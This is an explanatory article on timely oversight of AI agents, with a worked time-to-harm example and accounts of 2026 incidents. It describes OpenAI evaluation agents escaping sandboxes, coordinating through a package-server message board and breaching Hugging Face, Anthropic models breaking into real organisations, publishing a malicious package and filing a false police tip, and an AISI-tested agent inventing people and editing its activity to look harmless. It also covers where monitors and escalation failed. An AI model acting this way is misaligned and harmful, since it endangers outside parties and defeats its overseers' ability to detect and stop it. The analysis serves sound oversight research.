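# Seeing what autonomous AI systems do in time to prevent harm

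## What is oversight of an autonomous system, and when is it in time?

Oversight of an autonomous system means watching and judging what the system does, with the ability to correct or stop it. The subject developed around aircraft, nuclear plants and factory machinery. It now also covers AI agents, which are AI models that take a series of actions with tools, such as running code or using websites, to complete a task. Companies leave some of these agents working for hours at a time, and the people responsible for them may see very little of what they do during those hours.

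Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight. Anthropic, whose coding agent Nuro uses, says in its announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the agents improve scores on tests and hand over finished code changes for review by morning. An engineer who reads only the finished change doesn't see the commands the agent ran, the files it opened, or what it tried and abandoned.

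A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish. Its transcript is the stored record of the agent's inputs, its actions, their results and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it acts or answers. Few people will read all of that, so companies also use monitors, which are programs, often AI models themselves, that check an agent's reasoning or actions and flag or block some of them. (The "auto mode" in Anthropic's title is a monitor that approves commands in place of the user.) An evaluation is a test of what a model can or will do, and developers often run it before release with some safeguards switched off. A sandbox is an isolated computer environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it.

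Long unattended runs were still the exception at the start of 2026. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked without interruption for a median of about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand stretches had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, and by August Nuro's agents were working through the night. Chan, Ezell and colleagues had already warned in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) that agents might take several consequential actions in quick succession before any human noticed. They said people need visibility, by which they meant how much people can find out about which agents are running, what they are doing and what they have done.

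### Oversight and control

Regulators and companies often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish them by timing and purpose. Control happens before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens mostly afterwards, or at the level of policy and management, and aims to detect failures, repair them, or give people a reason to avoid future ones. On this account, oversight can also prevent harm, but only through a control, as when an alarm about odd behaviour leads someone to intervene.

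A sandbox is control, and reading a transcript the next morning is oversight. A monitor is control if it blocks an action and oversight if it sends a flag to an engineer. In the second case, the monitor's usefulness depends on what the engineer can then do.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, includes intervention in its definition of oversight, which requires people who both monitor a system and step in when they see a risk. This wider definition is more useful for asking whether anybody can stop a harm in progress. Manheim and Homewood's distinction still matters because people can easily mistake keeping logs for being in control.

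### Approving, watching and reviewing

A person can approve each of an agent's actions before it happens, watch with the power to interrupt, or review what happened afterwards. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call approval a gate and watching a switch. If the person does nothing, a gate blocks the action and a switch lets it proceed. An agent that waits for a click looks nearly the same on a screen as one that gives its user ten seconds to object, but the second will act even if the user is away.

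Approving each action suits tasks with few actions, where each one, such as a payment or a deletion, is important enough to think about for a minute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats this as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends requiring approval only at defined points, based on the action's risk and reversibility.

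Routine makes people approve actions less carefully long before approval becomes impossible. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they seem to think about plans and approve commands with little thought. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan still cannot catch an error in the details of one step. Baum and Laux deny that a person who clicks "approve" without judgement is an overseer at all. That seems right, because such a person is just another predictable step in the process.

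Watching a system works when it is slow enough to follow and the watcher understands it. Pilots supervise automatic flight guidance this way, but nobody could supervise a car's fuel injection, because it runs too fast. Manheim and Homewood also doubt that anyone can usefully watch an AI model change the code of a complex system, since even the system's developers often don't understand what a change will do. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem when several agents interact at superhuman speed.

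People drift from approving to watching anyway. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% among users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign of active monitoring, which may be right, but the interruption rate doesn't include problems that nobody caught.

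Review afterwards suits work that people can undo. In Manheim and Homewood's example, banks miss some fraud as it happens but catch it soon enough to reverse the transaction. Most agent work appears to be reversible. Anthropic used an AI model to classify a sample of nearly a million agent actions, and it classified only 0.8% as irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions in one sample from one company, and the percentage doesn't show how much harm the worst of them could have done. Even when review comes too late for the case at hand, people can use what they learn to prevent a repeat.

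For Baum and Laux, oversight is in time if the person can intervene before the output takes effect, however long that takes. By this test, the Nuro engineer's morning review is in time for the code change, because she can reject it before it enters the product. But if the agent deleted a shared file or sent a message at two o'clock, her review is too late to prevent it.

Some work fits none of these arrangements well. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) considers a hypothetical head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. If she approves each item, the agent saves her little work. If she reads a summary every Friday, she may miss that the agent sent a confidential detail to a journalist on Tuesday. The paper proposes setting limits beforehand, including the conditions under which the agent must stop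 and ask, and revising them after inspecting what it did. It offers this as a complement to watching and reviewing. Setting limits could hardly replace them, since someone still has to check whether the limits held.

### Four links that can fail

"Oversight integrity" is not an established term. As a working definition, oversight has integrity when its records are complete and true, people understand its warnings, and its overseers can act in time. It depends on the record, people's understanding, the warning message and the overseers' power to act, and any one of these can fail while the other three work.

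If a transcript omits an action, or the logs are scattered across several systems, nobody later in the oversight process can make up for the missing information. Even a complete transcript can mislead. The Singapore Consensus cites Anthropic research that found a model's chain of thought does not always match the reasoning behind its action.

Someone then has to understand the record. The Consensus distinguishes auditability (whether people can reconstruct what an agent did) from legibility (whether they can make sense of it). A log with ten thousand accurate entries may be fully auditable and still not help its reader understand what the agent was doing.

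The message matters because the person who understands a warning is often not the person who can stop the system. OpenAI had early warnings about its agents in 2026, but the warnings did not stop the agents.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an effective overseer needs the power to act, as well as self-control and fitting intentions. Someone who can only observe lacks the power to act, and so does someone with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Bad timing can also take this power away. If an agent asks its user only after taking an irreversible action, the user has no control over the outcome and has received what *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls a notification.

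Most of this has close parallels in the research. Gaube and colleagues list available information, its detection and correct interpretation, an overseer able to act, and an intervention that is feasible in the circumstances. They don't list the message separately. They describe overseers passing warnings to one another, but treat this as part of the overseer's general capability. The message deserves separate treatment wherever an organisation splits the work between people who look and people who decide, which is nearly everywhere in a sizeable company.

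### The time condition

Every link takes time. Manheim and Homewood describe a speed mismatch in which harm arrives sooner than a person can understand and react. For an organisation where one person notices and another decides, the condition for avoiding it is:

time to detect + time to understand + time to escalate + time to act < time to harm

Both sides are measured from the action that will lead to the harm. Escalating means passing a warning to someone with more authority or wider knowledge.

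In an invented case, an agent is tidying a retailer's customer database overnight, and at 01:00 it starts deleting real customers' records that it has mistaken for duplicates. The company can restore them from a backup until 07:00, when a new backup overwrites the good one. The time to harm is therefore 360 minutes. A monitor checks the database every hour and raises a flag at 02:00. The night technician needs 30 minutes to work out that the deletions are wrong. He has no authority to stop the agent, so he emails the owner of the database, who gave the agent its task. She reads the email when she arrives at 08:30 and halts the agent at 08:40, 100 minutes after the good backup was overwritten.

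Suppose the company had bought a better monitor, one that flags a bad deletion within a minute. The technician would have understood the problem by 01:31, 59 minutes sooner, but his email would still have sat in the owner's inbox until 08:30. Giving the technician the owner's phone number would have helped more. If the owner had answered a call within 20 minutes, the old hourly monitor would have been fast enough.

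| Minutes | Hourly monitor, email | One-minute monitor, email | Hourly monitor, phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Understand | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Escalate | 360 | 419 | 20 |
| Act | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total (limit: 360) | 460 | 460 | 120 |
| Agent stops at | 08:40 | 08:40 | 03:00 |

Faster detection helps when detection is the slow step. If the monitor had run once a day, it would have been the thing to fix. But a company can measure and improve its monitor for years without learning that the delay comes from alerts sitting in someone's inbox.

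The condition also largely explains when each form of human involvement is suitable. Approval holds the action back, so the time to harm doesn't start running until the person has decided. This matters when harm follows at once, as with a message that nobody can recall, because the time to harm is close to zero and monitoring can't be quick enough. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) accordingly calls for agents that perform irreversible actions to have confirmation prompts before high-impact steps. When harm builds up from many small actions, the time to harm may be weeks, but detection may also take weeks because no single action looks wrong.

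In the invented case everyone knows the deadline, but real overseers have to guess it, usually while they are still working out what the agent is doing. When stopping the agent has little downside, this uncertainty is a good reason to stop it before investigating.

### A named person with authority

The night technician was awake, competent and correct, and the retailer could truthfully tell an auditor that a human had been present throughout. But the retailer had no accountable person on duty, meaning someone who must answer for the system's effects and has the authority to change or stop it.

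Naming that person matters because when people share a duty, each can assume that another is handling it. When Gaube and colleagues tried out a template for documenting oversight on a hiring system, writing down the roles revealed this risk between two formally designated overseers.

Naming an overseer who has no authority can be worse than naming no one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* uses the term "liability sponge", from a legal analysis by Fink, for an overseer who is held responsible for failures that he could not realistically have prevented. If the retailer had put the technician's name on the form and changed nothing else, he would have taken the blame and the customer records would still be gone. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, addresses this for high-risk systems by requiring organisations that deploy them to assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence,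 training and authority", with the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*).

Manheim and Homewood treat accountability as a requirement separate from oversight, since even meaningful oversight does not ensure that anyone answers for the result. Baum and colleagues would hold the person who sets an agent to work answerable, whether or not she was at fault, because she had the earlier opportunity to take precautions. On that view, being asleep does not excuse the owner of the database, because she left an agent running all night with nobody awake who was allowed to stop it.

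## Why did early warnings at OpenAI in 2026 fail to stop its agents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had been getting signs of trouble since May. Its staff could take a server offline within hours, and did so on 5 July, but they didn't understand what the agents were doing. The retailer's night technician, by contrast, understood the danger but had no authority to stop the agent.

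The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether models can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents could still fetch software from an internal package server, and much of the harmful activity went through that server. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, caused some of it. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks before. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and some tried increasingly risky ways to pass.

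### Ten weeks of signals

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May. During a training run, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note on the package server asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone. The next day, other agents found notes like this and started leaving their own, and the server became an improvised message board. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI saw the first note at the time.

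By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet, which their task rules forbade. Around that date an internal team observed cases of this and saw an agent using the message board. OpenAI has published almost nothing else about what the team observed, so outsiders don't know how the team interpreted it or whom it told. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning from any OpenAI employee.

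On 27 June a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about probing of OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) includes this alert among the signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". "Missed" seems wrong for 27 June, because staff investigated the alert and correctly identified its source before judging that the run could continue.

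Late on 4 July, the agents used the package server so heavily that it stopped working. Monitoring raised an alert the next day, and responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness they had found and brought up a rebuilt server at 01:16 on 6 July. They treated the episode as a break-in at one server. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and that afternoon they started a new message board.

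On 10 July an agent found publicly exposed, working credentials of Hugging Face users. At 04:38 on 11 July agents extracted the first confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its customers. By the end they had run their own commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

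Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials connected with the package server, and responders traced it to ExploitGym. They saw no link to Hugging Face until 20 July, when Hugging Face credentials turned up among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and it told OpenAI that it had come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

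When OpenAI first disclosed its role on 21 July, it did not mention any of the signals from May, June or early July (OpenAI, 2026). It called its findings preliminary and may not have connected the earlier signals yet.

### How much time there was

| Signal | Who received it | What they did | Days from first breach of Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and forbidden internet access, about 26 May | An internal team | Unknown | 46 before |
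| Network probing, 27 June | On-call responders | Advised that the run could continue | 14 before |
| Server outage and break-in, 5 July | Incident responders | Rebuilt the server | 6 before |
| Hugging Face's announcement, 16 July | OpenAI, as a customer | Asked about its own data | 5 after |
| Unusual use of credentials, 19 July | Incident responders | Began stopping the runs | 8 after |

To apply the time condition, suppose the clock starts at 00:06 on 8 July, when agents got back onto the internet. The first data left Hugging Face about 76.5 hours later. OpenAI's alert came after 276 hours, and its staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours after that, at about 281.5 hours. Detection took 98% of that time, so a faster monitor looks like the obvious remedy.

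Measuring the delay from 26 May leads to a different diagnosis. People noticed the forbidden internet access around the time it began, more than six weeks before the harm, so a faster monitor could hardly have detected it much sooner. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the delay occurred because the observation never reached a person who would order a stop.

Counting from May seems more informative. The agents in July got around the restrictions by a different route, so blocking the May route wouldn't have been enough. But if OpenAI had paused the runs until somebody understood why isolated agents were talking to each other, the July attack would probably not have happened.

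Even the quickest response came too late to prevent some of the harm. On 19 July the alert went off at 12:03. By 14:43 the agents were reading what turned out to be 956 stored secrets belonging to OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, 334 minutes after the alert. They would have had to act within 160 minutes to stop the agents before that point.

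That alert also depended partly on luck. OpenAI says the agents triggered it by going back to breaking into OpenAI's own network, which was separate from their attack on Hugging Face. The detection delay, meaning the time between a harmful action and a responsible person learning of it, was about nine days for the Hugging Face breach. It could easily have been longer if the agents had left OpenAI's network alone, because the company might then have learned of its role only when someone at Hugging Face recognised the name of its server.

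### The same agents on a repaired server

On 6 July OpenAI's responders had reason to think they had dealt with the problem. They had found out how the agents took control of the server, closed that route and told the software's developer. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed that day, so anyone who checked would have seen the repair working. The rebuild had cleared the message board as a side effect. OpenAI kept a copy of the old storage, but the running system no longer held the plainest evidence that the agents had been cooperating.

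Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, warns that restarting a repaired service can seem like a return to normal, and that people may then take the repair as sufficient reason to continue. An outage is a familiar problem, and everyone knows it is over when the server works again. Agents also kept finding ways out of their isolation, and it was much less clear what would count as solving that problem, since a working server was no evidence either way.

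*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) says that a person who gives an agent a goal also gives it "delegated discretion", the judgement about how to reach that goal. OpenAI's repair removed one method but did not reduce that discretion. The agents went back to the same evaluation, with the same unsolved tasks, and found another way out within about a day of the restart.

The research model was also trained partly while the first message board and the forbidden internet access existed. Looking back through the records, OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorised communication rose sharply over one of the training runs that went into the model. It also found cases where an agent had probed its surroundings for an unintended way to finish a task and received a reward for succeeding. Leaving the May observation unresolved therefore kept a security hole open for a few more weeks while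 OpenAI was developing the model, and rebuilding a server couldn't undo the training from that period.

### Who knew about the message board

OpenAI says the message board's existence and the significance of the communication "were not apparent" to the leaders of the July response. It hasn't explained why, and says it is still reviewing how its processes shaped the response.

The warnings probably failed because each team saw only part of what was happening. Singh calls these partial views. A researcher who reads a transcript sees odd model behaviour, a security system detects suspicious credentials, and the person who runs the server sees a fault. Each of these suggests a different response, but none suggests stopping the evaluation and finding out what the agents are doing together. OpenAI's technical report partly supports this explanation. It acknowledges that agents' behaviour doesn't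 always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams.

This explains May fairly well, if the internal team was a research team, which OpenAI hasn't said. It doesn't explain June, because the people who traced the 27 June alert to the message board were incident responders themselves. Eight days later, the leaders of another incident response on the same server didn't know that the board existed, so the knowledge was lost within incident response, somewhere between the on-call staff and those leaders. The decision to let the run continue may have contributed. Once staff have judged an alert acceptable, they have little reason to report it upwards, and the next team starts from nothing. That's a guess, but it would explain how a correct finding was lost so quickly.

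Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires knowing the system, observing its actions, controlling its behaviour and intervening in time. Builders of the products they studied mostly provided ways to intervene and sometimes ways to control, but neglected knowledge and observation. Their findings concern people who use agents and come from fieldwork in a biology laboratory, so they may not apply to a security team at an AI company. Still, the July responders had the same imbalance. They could shut down a server in an evening, but they didn't know that the agents had been meeting there for eight weeks.

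The companies also failed to share information. When OpenAI and Hugging Face spoke on 17 July, OpenAI was asking as a possible victim. Hugging Face later reported that it had found OpenAI's server name during its investigation. If it already had the name on 17 July, asking where the attack came from might have saved three days.

### One transcript at a time

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined the July records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the new message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

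OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If the number was 20,000, to take an illustrative figure, then 6% of them used the board. A reviewer who opened ten transcripts at random would have had a 46% chance of finding at least one participant, and a reviewer who opened fifty would have had about a 95% chance. So a fairly modest effort would probably have turned up a participant. Agents wrote about the board openly (one reasoned, "We've found other agents!"), so a single transcript could show that it existed.

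But a single transcript couldn't show what the agents were achieving together. On 10 July one agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them, and agents with entirely different tasks used them later. The discovery and the intrusions were in separate transcripts, so a reviewer who had only one of them would have understood a fraction of the attack. Wijk and colleagues also sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work, directly or through others, from one coordinating agent. A reviewer who read only one of those nine transcripts would have seen an agent accept a request from an unknown source, without seeing that hundreds of others were doing the same.

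In an example from Passi and Singh's fieldwork, biologists asked an agent to average the walking speeds of a group of flies. The agent used a single fly's speed for the whole group, and by chance its answer fell within the accepted range. Checking the answer would not have exposed the mistake, but the scientists caught it when they reviewed how the agent had worked. One record was enough because the whole error occurred within one run. At OpenAI, however, the important facts lay in the connections between runs, which a company can miss even if it reads every transcript carefully.

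Singh therefore argues that adding reviewers doesn't help unless somebody combines their findings into a judgement about the whole evaluation. There is a lot to combine. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that the outside investigators had to rely heavily on AI to get through 70,000 messages and 1,300 transcripts in six days.

The package server was a simpler place to look. The agents had gathered their messages there, so someone who inspected it could learn what no number of people reading transcripts would have found. The responders of 27 June had apparently done some version of this.

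### The monitors that weren't running

OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' chains of thought. It used them on many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. This mattered because the agents were frank in their chains of thought about what they were doing. One reasoned that the group was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized", then went on to consider the goal.

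OpenAI's later test suggests that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. On 19 July, staff stopped the first runs five and a half hours after an alert, so a day would have been enough if they had chosen to stop. On 27 June, they also had an alert and a correct account of its source, but the run continued. Running the monitors would have considerably improved OpenAI's chances of preventing the breach, but someone would still have had to decide that a message board among isolated agents was a reason to halt an evaluation.

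Months before July, at least two employees emailed executives to say that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures.

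*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, includes a reply from OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri. He said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but needs to improve faster. Times reporters saw the messages themselves, which is fairly strong evidence that executives knew of the general worry. It doesn't show that the emails concerned ExploitGym in particular, or that any executive knew about the message board.

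### Two theories of how failure builds up unseen

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into accidents for his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He found that disasters usually follow an "incubation period", when events pile up that conflict with people's beliefs about the dangers they face, and nobody notices or understands them. The information often exists, but it's scattered among people who never put it together. Turner also described decoys, well-defined problems that people deal with properly while a vaguer and more serious one continues. The incubation period ends when an event makes the old beliefs impossible to hold.

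Much of Turner's theory fits what happened at OpenAI. People there believed that the sandbox kept agents apart from each other and from the internet. Events that contradicted this belief accumulated for 60 days, from the first message to the breach of Hugging Face. The July outage is close to a textbook decoy, since responders competently fixed a broken server and sent the agents back to work. Turner's theory also predicts that people in the organisation had the knowledge but did not put it together, which is what OpenAI says about the leaders of the July response.

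The theory fits 27 June less well, because the same responders had the alert, its source and the message board in view at once that day. If scattered information had been the only problem, they should have stopped the run. The theory is also a little too easy to satisfy, because almost any disaster has earlier events that people can call its incubation period in hindsight.

Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in January 1986 when a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had seen damage to such seals on earlier flights. Each time they analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, and each safe return made the next judgement easier. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the engineers followed their procedures and hid nothing, but over several years they came to see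 the damage as normal.

Singh applies her account of normalization to OpenAI's decision to restart the evaluations after the repair. He says earlier decisions to proceed can become grounds for accepting further problems. The danger is real, but the restart is a poor example of it. Normalization happens only when people remember the earlier anomalies and have got used to them. The leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board, so they can't have come to see it as normal.

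The decision of 27 June is a better candidate for Vaughan's theory. Responders saw agents that were supposed to be isolated cooperating with each other, and treated this as acceptable in an evaluation. The theory would explain their advice very well if they had seen similar behaviour several times before and grown used to it, but if this was the first time, they simply made a bad decision. OpenAI hasn't published what they were thinking or what they had seen before, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The events also took place over about two months, and different people may have made each decision, whereas the shuttle engineers had years of flights to get used to the damage.

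Vaughan also wrote about schedule pressure at NASA, and the executives' reported reply about releasing models on time seems to reflect similar pressure. But if the executives understood the risk of poor monitoring and accepted it for the sake of speed, that part of the failure didn't build up unnoticed.

The remedy depends on which theory is right. If Turner is right about 5 July, OpenAI needed to bring the May and June observations to the people deciding whether to restart. If Vaughan is right about 27 June, more information would have done little for the on-call staff, who already had the essential facts. They needed someone from outside their group to ask why this was acceptable. Singh's proposal covers both cases. Before work resumes, a safety team would review the findings of research and security staff, with the authority to refuse a restart.

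### Where hindsight misleads

At OpenAI, these five signals were mixed in with everything else that happened in those weeks, so the danger would have been less obvious than a table of them makes it look. OpenAI hasn't said how many other alerts its responders handled or how many were false alarms, so it's hard to judge how much the 27 June alert should have stood out.

The setting also made the signals weaker. ExploitGym tests whether agents can hack, so a responder who received an alert about an agent hacking could easily conclude that the test was working. Similarly, in May, a team that saw an agent on the internet without permission may well have taken it for routine cheating. OpenAI says that agents often cheat in training and evaluations, and that the vast majority of this involves finding answers on public websites or in old versions of code. Vaughan made the same point about the *Challenger*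 accident, where signals that looked glaring afterward had seemed ambiguous or routine to the engineers who received them.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it published the same day, it wrote "should have". "Could have" seems fair for late May, when the behaviour looked like a familiar nuisance and nobody had reason to expect an attack on another company.

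OpenAI should have paused the tests after the warnings of 27 June and 5 July. The sandbox was meant to keep the agents isolated, and by 27 June responders had established that they weren't. By 5 July they knew that an intruder had taken administrator-level control of a server inside the supposedly controlled environment. Either finding was enough to justify delaying the tests until someone could explain it, even if nobody could foresee what would happen with Hugging Face.

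The best defence of the on-call staff is that they may have had a good reason not to stop the agents that outsiders haven't heard. Singh wants companies to record the evidence and reasons behind any decision to restart, so that others can examine them later. This rule would also be useful for decisions not to stop. If the staff recorded their reasons on 27 June, OpenAI hasn't published them, so outsiders have to judge the decision mainly by what happened two weeks later.

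## How late do companies find failures in their own records?

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search old transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations for signs that a Claude model had reached the internet from a sandbox that should have had no connection to it. Staff began the search on 23 July, found such signs the same day and stopped all the company's cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day they had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a model had broken into the systems of real organisations.

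Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs. The three incidents occurred in six of those runs, four of which attacked the same company. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside company, had built the environments. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In the incident with the most serious impact, a model took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5, an invitation-only model, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it.

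By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed anything, and nobody had complained. PyPI's security software had automatically removed the malicious package, which protected other users but didn't alert Anthropic. A developer therefore can't rely on victims to report what its agents have done.

An incident in April went undetected for between 85 and 114 days, depending on the day it happened. Roughly 99% of that time passed before anyone started looking. The search itself took about a day, so a faster search tool would have saved a day at most. Anthropic had no reason to look until it learned of a competitor's bad news.

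### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it relied on an AI agent for the first search. In September, Anthropic reported that this search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR to examine. In one of the missed runs, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out a fourth break-in.

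The company found the failures six to eight months after they happened. In the January run, the model broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. The session ended only when the model used up its computing budget, SecurityWeek reports. The model's attempt to quit would have given anyone watching an unusually clear cue to step in.

The discovery led Anthropic to widen its search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from model training and from many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that had signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

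That result is fairly reassuring about break-ins of this kind. If the search caught only half of such incidents, it would have had about a 6% chance of catching all four. But its designers already knew what the four looked like, so catching them is weaker evidence that the search would catch something unfamiliar.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form and said it might have information about a case. The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports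 that Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

The submission had been in the police website's tip records the whole time, marked as spam. The spam label kept a false tip from wasting a detective's time, but it also meant that no detective saw the tip and asked who had sent it.

Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of such behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic reports that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact, and rates them as much less severe than the break-ins. That rating seems right, but it also shows how a large search can leave out less severe cases. In September Anthropic could truthfully say that it had found nothing else as bad as the four break-ins, even if the transcript of the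 police tip was among the 481 million.

### Three days at a British testing body

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found its failure much sooner. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI's *Incident Report* dates the agents' unsanctioned actions to 25–28 July, so the earliest went undetected for about three days.

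AISI had tested seven models in 122 runs. In ten of those, an agent took action against real people or organisations that went beyond its task. Nine of the ten involved Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, out of its 35. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) repeats the count for Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anyone who found the project later might have seen only the edited version, so AISI needed its own records to work out what had happened.

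AISI found the problem quickly partly because somebody was watching its network traffic, and partly because the agent happened to use Tor, which is conspicuous. An agent doing the same things over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for much longer. AISI acknowledges that general security monitoring caught the problem afterwards, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation live. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI then scanned around 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour it had missed.

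Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says that on 4 August two outside testing organisations disclosed new cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic models.

OpenAI's list of known failures also grew as the company kept reviewing its logs. In September it disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour, according to Fortune. The same month, independent investigators found that its agents had used more than ten websites that OpenAI hadn't previously disclosed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*. Outsiders also reported posts that the agents had left on a German wiki. People without access to a developer's logs can at least find what an agent posts on a public website.

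### How long the failures went unseen

| Event | Date (2026) | Date found | Delay | Finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | 6–8 months | Anthropic staff collecting files for METR |
| Earliest break-in in Anthropic's July disclosure | April | 24 July | 85–114 days | Anthropic staff, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | About 9 days | OpenAI's incident responders, following up an alert |
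| False police tip | 18 July | By 7 October | Up to 81 days | Anthropic |
| Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | About 3 days | AISI's security team, following up an alert |

An alert from a system running at the time led to the discovery in the two cases with short delays, while the failures with the two longest delays were found when somebody opened old files for an unrelated reason. Five cases are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits the idea that companies leave stored transcripts unread until something prompts a search.

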